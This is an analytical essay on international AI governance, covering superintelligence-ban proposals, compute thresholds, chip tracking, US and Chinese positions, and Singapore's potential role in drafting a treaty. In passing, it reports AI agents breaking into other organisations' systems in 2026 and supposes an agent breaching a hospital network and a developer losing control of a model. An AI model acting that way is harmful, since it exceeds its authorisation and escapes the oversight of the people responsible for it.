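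A halt is the most restrictive demand, and calls for one grew after AI agents broke into other organisations' systems in July 2026. In September, Miotti urged governments to act instead of waiting for "another warning shot" (*Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, 2026). On the same day, US lawmakers unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026).

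The ban in the MIRI draft could last for decades. Governments would lift it after researchers had a record of solving alignment problems, the difficulties of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The draft also restricts research into more efficient training, since better methods would let developers build stronger models within the same limit. It exempts specific uses such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues admit that the world would forgo useful AI capabilities, that the United States would give up its lead and that inspections might leak secrets. They accept these drawbacks because they think the alternative could kill everyone.

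They don't expect states to agree to all this at once. An appendix proposes stages, starting with confidence-building and transparency measures, so a voluntary first stage isn't necessarily a defeat for advocates. But unlike Wong's pilot, the MIRI draft specifies the last stage.

Advocates may still lose patience with general calls for cooperation. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, welcomed the calls for pacing and coordination that leaders made at the UN in September. But in *Statement: World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026), he said the urgency of the situation "requires practical solutions."

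### Immature tests, ageing thresholds and absent powers

The advocates largely agree with the Singapore government that tests are still immature. Scholefield and colleagues write that nobody yet knows how to create evaluations that are valid, reliable and comprehensive. Small changes to a prompt can alter a model's score significantly, and testers can't anticipate every way a model might cause harm. Britain's AI Security Institute has said that its evaluations can't certify a system as safe. A fixed pass mark might therefore give dangerous models official approval.

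One answer is to start with duties that don't depend on new science. Auditors in other high-risk industries have long inspected security and management, and Scholefield and colleagues think governments could reasonably require the same inspections of AI developers now. A treaty could also give public testers a right of access without setting a pass mark, and leave the testing methods to an annex. This seems right, and it answers most of the objection to mandatory testing. It is a weaker answer when the rules would make a test result automatically stop a model's release.

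Scher and colleagues draw the more radical conclusion that if nobody can tell when a model will become dangerous, governments should set conservative limits and stop well short of that point. Whether this is right depends on how great you think the danger is. They write that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10%. At that level, poor tests are a good reason to stop, but someone who thinks the chance is one in a million will want to wait for better tests before setting limits.

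Fixed thresholds also go out of date because reaching a given level of ability takes less compute over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take about 10²³ in two years and less than 10²² in a little over four. By then, developers could train an equally capable model without reaching the draft's monitoring level. The requirement can also drop suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it about sevenfold by itself.

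The usual remedy, as with an annex of tests, is to let somebody revise the thresholds. Miotti and Wasil suggest that member states meet at least once a year, while compute-policy specialists Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler suggest revisions as often as every couple of months. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately if delay posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. That is fast enough, but it would let one official outlaw a company's project overnight. States that value a stable regulatory environment, as Singapore does, might find this power harder to accept than the original threshold.

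Lower thresholds are also harder to enforce. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines the enforcement measures in eight proposals, including the MIRI draft. It divides enforcement into finding hidden chips, tracking new ones and preventing misuse of those in monitored facilities. Finding hidden chips was the first of these to become unworkable as thresholds fell. Satellites reliably spot data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. The MIRI limit of 16 H100s is about 600 times lower. Epoch AI, a research group, used public sources to locate facilities with 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch looked only for large sites, and governments could find more with informants and intelligence services.

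Tracking new chips is much more promising, because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect a tracking system to work today, and in the worst case governments could stop production. But they assess only technical feasibility, and stopping production would be a much bigger political decision than tracking chips. Every year without tracking adds to the stock of chips that inspectors would later have to find.

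Limits on research are even harder to check. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to interview many of them and watch where they work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that few experts can currently advance the frontier and that testing ideas requires compute, but also that AI research is likely to be automated. If AI agents do most of the research, interviews with human researchers will reveal much less.

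The hardest objection to answer is that a treaty protects nobody if the leading states refuse to join. Scher and colleagues accept most of it. They wrote in 2025 that neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt. They estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

The *Global Call*'s organisers reply that groups of smaller countries have made binding treaties without the largest military powers, and cite the bans on landmines and nuclear weapons. The nuclear example isn't very encouraging, because no state with nuclear weapons has joined that treaty. Countries can protect their own people by keeping landmines out, but promising not to build a dangerous model doesn't protect a country without frontier developers from one built elsewhere.

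Another reply is that the leading states would benefit from joining. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. In the second part, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they contend that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Both claims would have to be true, because even if both governments prefer joint restraint to a race, neither will hold back for long if it suspects the other of cheating.

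Trade restrictions could pressure states that aren't persuaded. Under the plan by Trager and colleagues, countries that didn't join would lose access to some AI markets and products. This would work best if the United States and China had already joined, but even without them, a large enough group of importing countries would have some influence over American and Chinese companies. If the conditions were too strict, though, most of those countries might not join, since deeper commitments tend to reduce participation.

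How much it matters if the United States or China refuses to join depends on the obligation. Twenty other countries could exchange incident reports and learn something useful. They could also require independent testing of models sold in their markets, and a developer might accept this to keep its customers. But if the United States or China rejected a halt on building frontier models, most of the countries observing it would be ones that weren't building such models anyway.

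## Whether light regulation makes Singapore acceptable to Washington and Beijing

Neither the United States nor China appears to have responded publicly to Singapore's idea of a framework convention, so one has to infer their views from their general statements about AI governance. On that evidence, Singapore's light regulation helps only a little. The US government objects to global AI rules whoever drafts them, and the Chinese government, which has strict AI rules of its own, has no obvious reason to prefer a drafter with lenient ones. Both governments seem comfortable dealing with Singapore, but they already were before it had an AI policy.

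### The American objection to global rules

The Trump administration set out its position on AI governance at a summit on 25 June 2026. The summit was held by Pax Silica, a US-led coalition that aims to secure AI supply chains, from minerals to chips. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity and said that governments should not approach AI primarily "through the lens of restriction". According to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026), more than 20 countries supported the initiative. Christopher Landau, the deputy secretary of state, said "We must dispel the myth of AI global governance" and named the UN as one of the places where it was developing.

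In February 2026, the United States and Paraguay were the only countries to vote against appointing the members of the UN's scientific panel on AI, which can only give advice. A US administration that opposed this panel is unlikely to welcome a treaty with inspectors.

Donald Trump repeated Washington's opposition to global AI rules at the General Assembly on 22 September, four days before Vivian Balakrishnan raised the idea of a convention there. He rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI and said the United States would watch the technology through its Department of Justice, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). On 19 November he told Asia-Pacific leaders at the APEC summit in Shenzhen that his government opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and wouldn't allow it. Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation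 of AI'* (2026) also quotes him as saying that AI has "some bad elements" that people must manage carefully. He seems willing to accept some safeguards, as long as no international body imposes them.

These statements make no exception for a drafter that regulates lightly at home. Singapore's domestic practice is close to what Helberg recommends, and American officials would probably find a draft from Singapore less irritating than the same draft from Brussels. But "any form" covers a mild treaty as well as a strict one. To satisfy Trump, Singapore would have to give up on a global agreement that regulates AI, which is the main point of the proposal.

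The United States can't veto the start of negotiations, because no country has a veto in the General Assembly. It could stay away, or attend and try to weaken the text. Its position may also change before there is a text to reject, because Trump's term ends in January 2029 and a UN treaty can easily take more than two years to negotiate. But even a friendlier president would need two-thirds of the Senate to consent to ratification. That requirement has kept the United States out of the law of the sea convention for decades, under several presidents who wanted to join.

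### China's support for the UN

China's government says it wants the UN to lead. On 28 September a journalist asked whether a new AI dialogue with the United States would be a sufficient framework for global governance. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun answered that China supports the UN's role as "the main channel" and would also talk to the United States, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). A convention negotiated at the UN, as Balakrishnan suggested, would fit that position well.

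Xi Jinping also favoured cooperation when he met Trump on the sidelines of APEC on 19 November. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), he said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Lawrence Wong had used nearly the same words in September, when he joined the *Call for Control*. The phrase is easy to agree on because it doesn't specify who has to do what.

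China has also proposed an institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang announced the proposal in July 2025 and offered Shanghai as the headquarters. Chinese officials present WAICO largely as a way to help developing countries share in the benefits of AI. If Singapore's draft created a new UN agency for AI, they might see it as a partner for WAICO or as a competitor, and the draft would have to allow for both possibilities.

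China's own laws seem to be the strongest evidence against the claim that light regulation attracts China. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow binding rules on content and training data. If a service could influence public opinion, the company must also carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. Since September 2025, companies have had to label AI-generated content as well. Chinese officials therefore have more experience with compulsory AI rules than Singaporean officials do, and they would not consider a duty to test models before release extreme.

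China's domestic AI rules don't mean it would accept a strict treaty. Under those rules, Chinese regulators do the checking, and much of what they check is whether the output is politically acceptable, whereas a treaty might require China to let foreign inspectors into its laboratories. China would also want to know how a treaty would affect its supply of chips. The United States announced tighter restrictions on advanced AI chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists export controls among the unresolved disputes. If a draft tracked or limited chips, as some frontier-risk advocates want, Chinese diplomats would read it with American export policy in mind and take little interest in how Singapore regulates its own banks and chatbots.

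### What the two powers have agreed with each other

Washington and Beijing have accepted some cooperation on AI, which they arranged directly with each other. On 20 September Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, proposed an incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. He kept chip export controls out of the talks, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Within a week Trump and Xi had agreed to the alert system at their Washington summit, along with a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI.

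*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official versions, which are almost identical except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. Neither version defines an incident. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) pointed out that nobody knew which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), the public statements in mid-November still didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

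Trump played down the deal almost immediately. "I would rather not integrate because we're leading by a lot," he told reporters, according to an Associated Press story published by KSL as *China and US agree to establish AI safety channel*. He also said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". An alert channel is compatible with both remarks because a country can warn its rival about an accident without slowing down or sharing its technology.

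It is unclear whether the round of US-China AI talks due in November took place. The first round was part of the September trade negotiations, as China's commerce ministry confirmed in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent expected the next round, in Shenzhen, to include an exchange of methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen, in a meeting of about an hour that also covered trade, Iran and Taiwan. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced a separate AI session or any exchange of testing methods.

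After the leaders' meeting, Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but added that "we didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Bessent told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). More than a week later, neither side had explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The Chinese account published by Xinhua mentions neither agreement. Joe Biden and Xi made a narrower but clearer commitment in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

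All of this would score low on obligation, precision and delegation, but it is still the best available guide to what both powers will tolerate. It also overlaps with the more modest half of Singapore's agenda. Wong's incident-reporting pilot and Singapore's work on common tests cover subjects that the two governments have said they want to discuss, and neither subject requires them to limit what their companies build.

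The September agreement also shows that Washington and Beijing don't need Singapore to talk to each other. But it leaves out every other country. If an American AI agent broke into a hospital network in Malaysia, the agreement wouldn't oblige either government to tell Malaysia. Singapore could usefully offer a similar arrangement for the excluded countries, and it might not need either power's consent to start.

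### The Russian resolution at the UN

The General Assembly's Second Committee approved Russia's draft resolution on AI in November by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The drafter's identity seems to have mattered more to governments than the strength of the text, which was mild by UN standards and imposed nothing on AI companies. According to EconoTimes, the draft affirmed the UN's role in bringing countries together on non-military uses of AI in development and addressed support for the existing scientific panel and Global Dialogue.

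The United States voted against the draft, saying it favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions had begun. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, objected mainly to the procedure. Japan, Switzerland and Norway also voted against the draft.

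Norway's vote is the most interesting because only two months earlier Norway had led the *Call for Control*, which asks UN members to explore a much more powerful institution. Norwegian diplomats can't have thought the Russian text gave the UN too much to do. They may have disliked the procedure, Russia taking the lead, or both. Singapore's advantage over Russia as a sponsor is unrelated to how Singapore regulates AI.

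Even so, the vote is discouraging for a treaty. Of the 136 countries that voted yes or no, 58% voted yes. Under the default two-thirds rule for adopting a treaty, the text would have needed 91 yes votes, 12 more than it got. A popular sponsor could win over some of the 47 countries that abstained. Zambia, for instance, abstained because poorer countries had no secured funding to take part properly in the next Global Dialogue, a problem that a drafter could address.

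News reports of the vote don't give Singapore's or China's position. The UN records votes by country, so anyone reading a treaty drafted by Singapore can easily check both. If Singapore voted yes, it was willing to oppose the United States and most of Europe at once over a fairly symbolic text. The text still has to go to the full General Assembly, where countries can change their votes.

### Singapore between WAICO and Pax Silica

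Both powers have invited Singapore into their own AI groups, but so far it has joined only the American one. It took part in the first Pax Silica meeting in Washington in December 2025 and signed the coalition's declaration, which is non-binding and mostly concerns secure supply chains. The declaration doesn't commit Singapore to the American view of AI regulation. Singapore signed the *Call for Control* three months after Helberg warned against seeing AI through the lens of restriction.

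The government is taking its time on WAICO. Josephine Teo told parliament in September that China had invited Singapore to participate, and that Singapore would consider the invitation alongside its wider engagement with China and others. CNA's *Josephine Teo on Singapore’s position on global AI cooperation initiatives* (2026) reports that ASEAN had no common position on either WAICO or Pax Silica, so Singapore has no regional position to follow or to cite as a reason for its choice.

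Joining both would be the most natural choice for a country that wants to chair talks between them, but Landau attacked WAICO by name in his June speech, so American officials would notice if Singapore joined it. If Singapore stayed out, Chinese officials might come to see it as part of the American camp. Its chances as a drafter are better the longer it can put off the decision without offending anyone. Whether to join is a much more delicate question for its neutrality than whether AI Verify is voluntary.

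### Four explanations for Singapore's acceptability

The timing counts against light AI regulation as the main reason Washington and Beijing accept Singapore. Singapore hosted two of the most sensitive meetings of the decade before it published its first AI governance framework in 2019. Xi met Taiwan's president, Ma Ying-jeou, there in 2015, the first meeting between leaders of the two sides since the Chinese civil war. Trump met North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un, there in 2018.

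Singapore's useful relations with both Washington and Beijing explain its acceptability to them better than its light regulation does. American ships and aircraft use Singapore's bases, and American companies are its largest foreign investors. China is its largest trading partner in goods, and Singapore has for years been one of the largest sources of foreign investment in China. Each power has something to lose by treating Singapore as an opponent, and each has seen Singapore's officials deal with the other for decades.

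Those officials also have a good reputation as negotiators. Besides the UN's cybersecurity working group, Singaporeans led the last stage of the law of the sea talks and, more recently, the talks on the treaty protecting marine life in the high seas. Such skill matters a lot in choosing someone to run a negotiation, but less to a government deciding whether to accept the result, because a skilful chair can't make a government want a treaty.

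Singapore's small size removes one reason to object to it, because it can't dominate other countries and has no frontier AI company that a treaty might favour. But size doesn't give anyone a reason to choose Singapore, since the world has many small states and the great powers don't hold summits in most of them.

A country can regulate AI lightly without being acceptable to both Washington and Beijing. Japan's AI law of 2025 carries no penalties, yet China would be very unlikely to welcome a Japanese draft, since relations deteriorated sharply in November 2025 over the Japanese prime minister's remarks on Taiwan. The United Arab Emirates has no general AI law, but American officials spent years restricting its access to advanced chips because of its links with China. A country can also hold a leading role at the UN with a binding AI law. South Korea's took effect in January 2026, and the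 General Assembly's president still chose the South Korean ambassador as a co-chair of the Global Dialogue.

The four main AI summits provide some evidence on the other side. Each host government asked the participants to endorse a voluntary text.

| Host | The host's AI rules at the time | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2023 | No general AI law | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| South Korea, 2024 | No general AI law yet | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
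| France, 2025 | EU AI Act | Refused | Endorsed |
| India, 2026 | No general AI law | Endorsed | Endorsed |

The United States endorsed the text every time the host regulated lightly and refused the only time the host didn't. China's decisions followed no such pattern. This is what you would expect if light regulation mattered to Washington but not to Beijing, and JD Vance, the US vice-president, used his Paris speech to attack heavy regulation, including Europe's.

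Four summits are a small sample, though, and the first two took place under Biden, who was much keener on international AI agreements than Trump. The two under Trump had different texts as well as different hosts. Britain, which had no general AI law, also refused to sign in Paris, complaining that the statement was unclear on global governance and had too little on national security. The Indian declaration was voluntary and very general. The most likely explanation is that the Trump administration will sign a sufficiently mild text, and that countries with light rules at home are more inclined to write one.

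If so, light regulation could make a Singapore draft acceptable to the United States only by making it weak. The other explanations don't have this drawback. A country that both powers trust could in principle propose a strict text, and its trade with them wouldn't weaken the text. The explanations overlap, however, since Singapore's light rules probably helped attract the American investment that gives Washington a reason to care about the relationship.

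### The price of signing the Call for Control

Neither the United States nor China had signed the *Call for Control* when its backers published it on 21 September, and Trump denounced international control of AI the next day. There is no public sign that either government has punished Singapore for signing, and Singapore should have noticed by now if they punished countries for supporting firmer rules. No American or Chinese official is known to have criticised it for signing. Anthropic agreed to work with the Singapore government on testing a few weeks after the call was published, and China hasn't publicly withdrawn Singapore's invitation to WAICO.

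That is mildly encouraging, but signing a non-binding text alongside American allies such as Germany and Australia was very safe. Retaliating against only one signatory would have been odd. A government can also show its displeasure privately, for example by taking longer over an export licence.

Sponsoring a resolution to open treaty negotiations would be much riskier, because Singapore's name would be on it and the United States would have to vote. Singapore also has more to lose than most countries, because it relies on American frontier models that the US government can bar foreigners from using. Singaporean officials might therefore soften a draft before anyone in Washington asked them to.

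### A welcome host with an unwelcome text

Singapore could be acceptable to the United States and China in several senses. They could send delegates to a meeting there, agree to a Singaporean chair, accept a Singaporean text as the basis for negotiation, or join the resulting treaty. Each step requires a greater commitment than the last. They have already taken the first step on AI, since delegates from both countries attended the standards meeting that Singapore hosted in April 2026.

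A country can work with a Singaporean chair and still reject the treaty, as the United States did with the law of the sea. Tommy Koh, a Singaporean diplomat, became president of the negotiating conference in 1981 and led it to a final text the following year. The American delegation worked with him throughout. In April 1982 the conference adopted the convention by 130 votes to 4, and opinions of Koh had little to do with how countries voted. The United States voted against it, mainly because it objected to the rules on mining the deep seabed. China voted in favour and later ratified.

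US Vice President JD Vance attended the 2025 AI summit in Paris, but his government then refused to sign the summit's statement. On present evidence, the Trump administration would probably also refuse to sign a binding convention proposed by Singapore, although American officials would probably attend the meeting and might even praise its organisation. China is more likely than the United States to join the negotiations, where it could spend years arguing over inspections and chips.

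## How much a drafting state controls a treaty's strength

If Singapore writes the first draft of an AI convention and the treaty turns out weak, Singapore may have wanted a weak treaty, or it may have wanted a strong one that other governments refused. The final wording could be the same in both cases.

The first draft is better evidence of what Singapore wanted, but it is imperfect because sensible drafters leave out what they expect to lose. The most informative clauses are those that the powerful states did not strongly oppose. If Singapore's draft were vague about incident alerts, which the United States and China have already accepted in principle, the vagueness would probably be Singapore's own choice. Leaving out laboratory inspections would reveal much less, since the United States would almost certainly reject them whatever Singapore thought.

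### Where a chair's influence comes from

Governments guard their sovereignty, but they give a chair power because large negotiations otherwise tend to fail, as the political scientist Jonas Tallberg explains in *Formal Leadership in Multilateral Negotiations* (2006). The agenda becomes overcrowded, and governments hide what they would accept, so they can miss a deal that all of them would prefer to no deal. A chair can solve both problems, but can also use the same powers to help their own country.

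The simplest power is control of the agenda. A chair who schedules incident reporting for the first morning and licensing for the last evening makes a treaty on incident reporting more likely, without having to argue against licensing.

A chair's text is also the starting point for negotiations, so a delegation that wants something else has to persuade the others to add it. A state that drafts without chairing gets the same advantage if the others agree to work from its draft.

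Only the chair, however, hears everyone's private position. Delegations tell the chair in confidence what they cannot accept, so the chair may be the only person who knows that two opposed governments could both accept a yearly audit. If several compromises would work, the chair can propose the one its own government likes best. The chair also has a lot of say over when to propose it. Delegations will criticize an early compromise in detail, but on the last night they may have to choose between accepting it and leaving without an agreement.

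In *Leadership and Negotiation in the European Union*, Tallberg tested this theory on six cases from 1999 to 2002. The presidency of the EU's Council, where member governments negotiate, rotated among member countries every six months. For each case, he reconstructed the talks from documents and interviews, then asked whether the result would have been the same if a country with different preferences had held the presidency.

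Two of the cases are about the agenda. Finland used its presidency to promote the Northern Dimension, a policy on cooperation with the EU's northern neighbours, including Russia. Germany used its presidency to delay a directive on recycling old cars, which German carmakers disliked. In two more cases, Germany and France brokered deals on the EU's budget and institutions. In the last two, Sweden spoke for all the member governments in talks on public access to EU documents, and Denmark did so in talks on enlargement. Tallberg finds that presidencies made agreement easier and moved the results towards their own preferences, and that both small and large countries did this.

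The German case is the most worrying precedent for anyone who wants a strong AI treaty, because Germany protected a domestic industry while it was chair. But it only delayed the car directive, which the EU adopted in 2000, after Germany's turn as chair had ended.

Tallberg chose cases in which the presidency held strong and unusual views. They are a good test of whether a chair can influence the result, but they can't show how often chairs do. Governments are also tolerant because the presidency rotates and each will get its turn. A UN conference usually elects its chair, and Tallberg expects states to elect someone whose country has moderate or weak preferences, or to appoint co-chairs who can watch each other. His chapter *Comparative perspectives* looks beyond the EU, and the book concludes that chairs have influence in world politics generally, but the evidence is mainly from other people's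 accounts. Blavoukos and Bourantonis, who studied four UN cases, relate a chair's influence to its mandate, its resources and the decision-making rules.

Tallberg also sets out a rival theory, in which chairs stay neutral because everyone expects them to and because they lose the delegations' trust if they take sides. This seems at least as plausible for Singapore, whose diplomats become chairs largely because other governments trust them.

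There is little sign that the two best-known Singaporeans to chair treaty talks passed domestic preferences into the binding texts. Much of the law of the sea convention was already drafted when Tommy Koh took over the talks in 1981. It gave coastal states rights over resources up to 200 nautical miles out, which was of little use to Singapore because it has close neighbours on every side. It also protected passage through straits, which Singapore badly wanted, but so did the American and Soviet navies. The high seas treaty of 2023, which Rena Lee steered to adoption, lets each state assess the environmental impact of the activities it controls. That looks a bit like AI Verify, but many other governments wanted it too. Both treaties are binding, so having a Singaporean chair evidently doesn't make a treaty voluntary.

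### What other states can refuse

A drafter's main problem is that everyone else has to agree. *Treaty-making and treaty evolution* (Gehring, 2007) describes environmental talks, which mostly run on consensus. Delegates remove objections one at a time until no disputed wording remains, rather than voting on a finished text. A determined government can therefore block almost anything, and the chair can't move the text far from what the most reluctant participants will accept.

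Consensus does help drafters in one way, though, because states that don't care about a passage count as agreeing to it. Gehring observes that these states tend to get used to the passage, and it becomes hard to reopen. Singapore's habits would therefore be most likely to survive in the parts of a treaty that few ministers read, such as technical annexes and reporting formats. The main duties would reflect what the large states could accept.

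Other governments can also write a rival text. In the talks before the 1985 ozone convention, the United States, Canada and the Nordic countries proposed restricting aerosols that contained chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main ozone-destroying chemicals. Several of these countries had already done so at home. The European Community proposed a cap on production capacity, which it had already adopted. Each side was proposing its own domestic law as the international rule, which would have cost its own industry almost nothing. Neither would accept the other's version, and the convention contained no limits on CFCs.

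States export their domestic rules, but other states notice and can propose their own. If Singapore proposed an international AI Verify, China could answer with a text based on its own registration system. Opponents can also try to move the talks to another forum. Gehring recounts that developing countries wanted to link climate change to economic development, so the General Assembly, rather than the UN's environment programme, launched the climate talks.

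A state that accepts most of a treaty may try to join with a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes a provision for that state alone. International law generally allows this unless the treaty forbids it or the reservation would defeat the treaty's purpose. The ozone, climate and tobacco conventions all forbid reservations. Such a ban can lead to a weaker text, because a government that can't opt out of a clause has more reason to demand a softer one for everyone.

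The last limit is that states can refuse to ratify. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against signing any climate treaty that exempted developing countries from new emissions limits or seriously harmed the American economy. Less than five months later, American negotiators agreed to the Kyoto Protocol, which exempted developing countries. The United States signed it in 1998 and never ratified it. It signed the tobacco convention in 2004 and has not ratified that either.

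Drafters have some control over how much damage a state does by refusing to join, because they propose how many ratifications a treaty needs before it takes effect. The Kyoto Protocol needed ratification by 55 countries, including industrialised countries that had produced 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. Once the United States refused, the protocol couldn't reach the emissions threshold without Russia, and it took effect only in 2005, after Russia ratified. If an AI treaty required ratification by both the United States and China, either could block it, but a treaty that required neither might take effect without covering most of the companies it was meant to govern.

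### Whether wide membership weakens the duties

A drafter who wants as many members as possible may have to ask less of each of them. The usual source for this idea is Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996). Other scholars had found that states mostly keep their treaty promises even when nobody punishes violations. Downs and his co-authors suspected that states kept these promises because they were easy to keep. They imagined a school orchestra that loses three-quarters of its rehearsals but makes no more mistakes than a better-funded rival, perhaps because it has switched to simpler music.

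They therefore measure a treaty's depth, or how far it requires states to depart from what they would otherwise have done. Depth is different from obligation, precision and delegation. For example, a binding, exact and well-policed duty to run tests that every frontier developer already runs would have no depth.

Deeper treaties create more temptation to cheat and so need stronger punishments. In one model, two countries begin with tariffs of 100%. A treaty to cut tariffs by 5% will hold if each country threatens to answer cheating with two rounds of retaliation. The largest cut they can sustain is about 37%, and it requires a threat to retaliate forever. The percentages depend on the model's assumptions, but the connection between depth and enforcement is convincing.

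Reluctant members can also weaken a treaty. According to Downs and colleagues, Mediterranean governments reached consensus on a pollution plan by removing every meaningful restriction on dumping, and pollution increased. They suggest that many deep agreements may have few members for similar reasons. But they are more cautious than the people who cite them, and answer "We do not know" when they ask whether states must sometimes choose between solving a problem and building a large community.

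Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, replies that the trade-off depends on whether all members have identical duties. He mainly criticizes a later model by the same three authors, in which members vote on a single policy for everyone. For example, eleven countries might be ranked from the one that wants the least pollution to the one that wants the most. If all eleven join and the majority decides, the sixth country's preferred limit wins. If only the first five join, the third country's stricter limit wins. Adding countries that want more pollution therefore loosens the limit for every member.

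The trade-off disappears in Gilligan's own model, where each country can have a different limit. In one example, four countries each want to emit 1 unit of pollution and a fifth wants to emit 2, so without a treaty they emit 6. A treaty among all five, with a looser limit for the fifth, reduces the total to about 2.2. If the four exclude the fifth, the total is about 3.5, because the fifth still emits 2 units and the other four together cut less when they get nothing from the fifth in return.

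In the model, the drafter also uses its position to shift the work of cutting emissions to other countries. When all five countries have the same preferences, the drafter keeps emitting about 0.49 units while the others each go down to 0.25. Singapore uses frontier AI models but doesn't build them, so under an AI treaty it would have little work to shift.

Gilligan's reply holds for many of the duties an AI treaty might contain. Countries with frontier developers could promise testing and access for evaluators while the rest promised only to report incidents, and more countries could join without weakening anyone's duties. But two of the model's assumptions fit AI badly.

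One assumption is that if any invited country refuses, the treaty stops until every invited country accepts a new proposal. Gilligan acknowledges that this is a limitation. In the five-country example, the fifth country would be better off staying outside a treaty among the other four, because it would benefit from their restraint without having to restrain itself. The United States could stay out of an AI treaty while the others went ahead.

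The model also adds up pollution across countries, so a cut in one is as good as a cut in another. Break-ins by badly supervised AI agents may work like this, since each developer that tests properly prevents some of them. But if one member's looser limit allowed it to build an extremely capable AI model and it lost control of that model, the other members' restraint would not have protected anyone. A cap on capabilities therefore has to be nearly identical for all members, which brings back the conflict between breadth and depth.

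There is some evidence about which clauses deter governments from ratifying treaties. In *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues compared more than 200 global environmental treaties. Treaties with specific obligations had fewer ratifications, while monitoring and enforcement provisions made no significant difference. Treaties with financial or technical assistance had more ratifications, as did those with procedures for settling disputes.

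This suggests that precise obligations deter countries from joining a treaty, but that some kinds of delegation may not. Singapore might lose few countries by creating an institution to monitor compliance, and could gain some by offering poorer countries help with testing. The finding is less reassuring about the strictest proposals, because the study covers only treaties that governments managed to conclude, and letting inspectors into an AI laboratory is a much bigger concession than most environmental monitoring.

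### A voluntary text and a binding text compared

Invented figures can illustrate the tradeoff between a treaty's breadth and its depth. A voluntary treaty that covered 90% of frontier development and cut the risk there by 10% would reduce total risk by 9%. A binding treaty that covered only 15% but cut the risk there by 50% would reduce total risk by 7.5%. The binding treaty would reduce total risk more only if it covered over 18% of development, since half of 18% is 9%.

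| Case | Development covered | Cut in risk there | Cut in total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary text | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Binding text | 15% | 50% | 7.5% |
| Binding text at the break-even point | 18% | 50% | 9% |
| Binding text after a third of covered development moves away | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| Both texts at once | 15% binding, 75% voluntary | 50% and 10% | 15% |
| Voluntary text that later becomes binding | 90% | 50% | 45% |

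States can adopt both texts. If the countries in the binding group also belong to the voluntary one, the two together cut the risk by 15%, more than either would alone. A framework convention with an optional protocol works roughly this way.

The basic calculation assumes that all frontier development is equally risky. But the countries that accept binding rules may have the most careful developers, in which case covering 15% of development removes much less than 7.5% of the risk. The calculation also assumes that the voluntary text causes the whole 10% cut. If companies would have run the same tests anyway, the text has no depth and the true cut is zero.

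Relocation would make the binding text less effective. The table shows the effect of a third of the covered development moving to countries outside the treaty, and the result would be worse if it moved somewhere with laxer rules than before. How serious this is depends on the treaty's wording. A company can escape a duty that applies where it trains its models by moving the laboratory, but a duty that applies wherever it sells them is harder to escape. With a sales rule, a group of countries that had many customers and no frontier developers might comfortably pass 18%.

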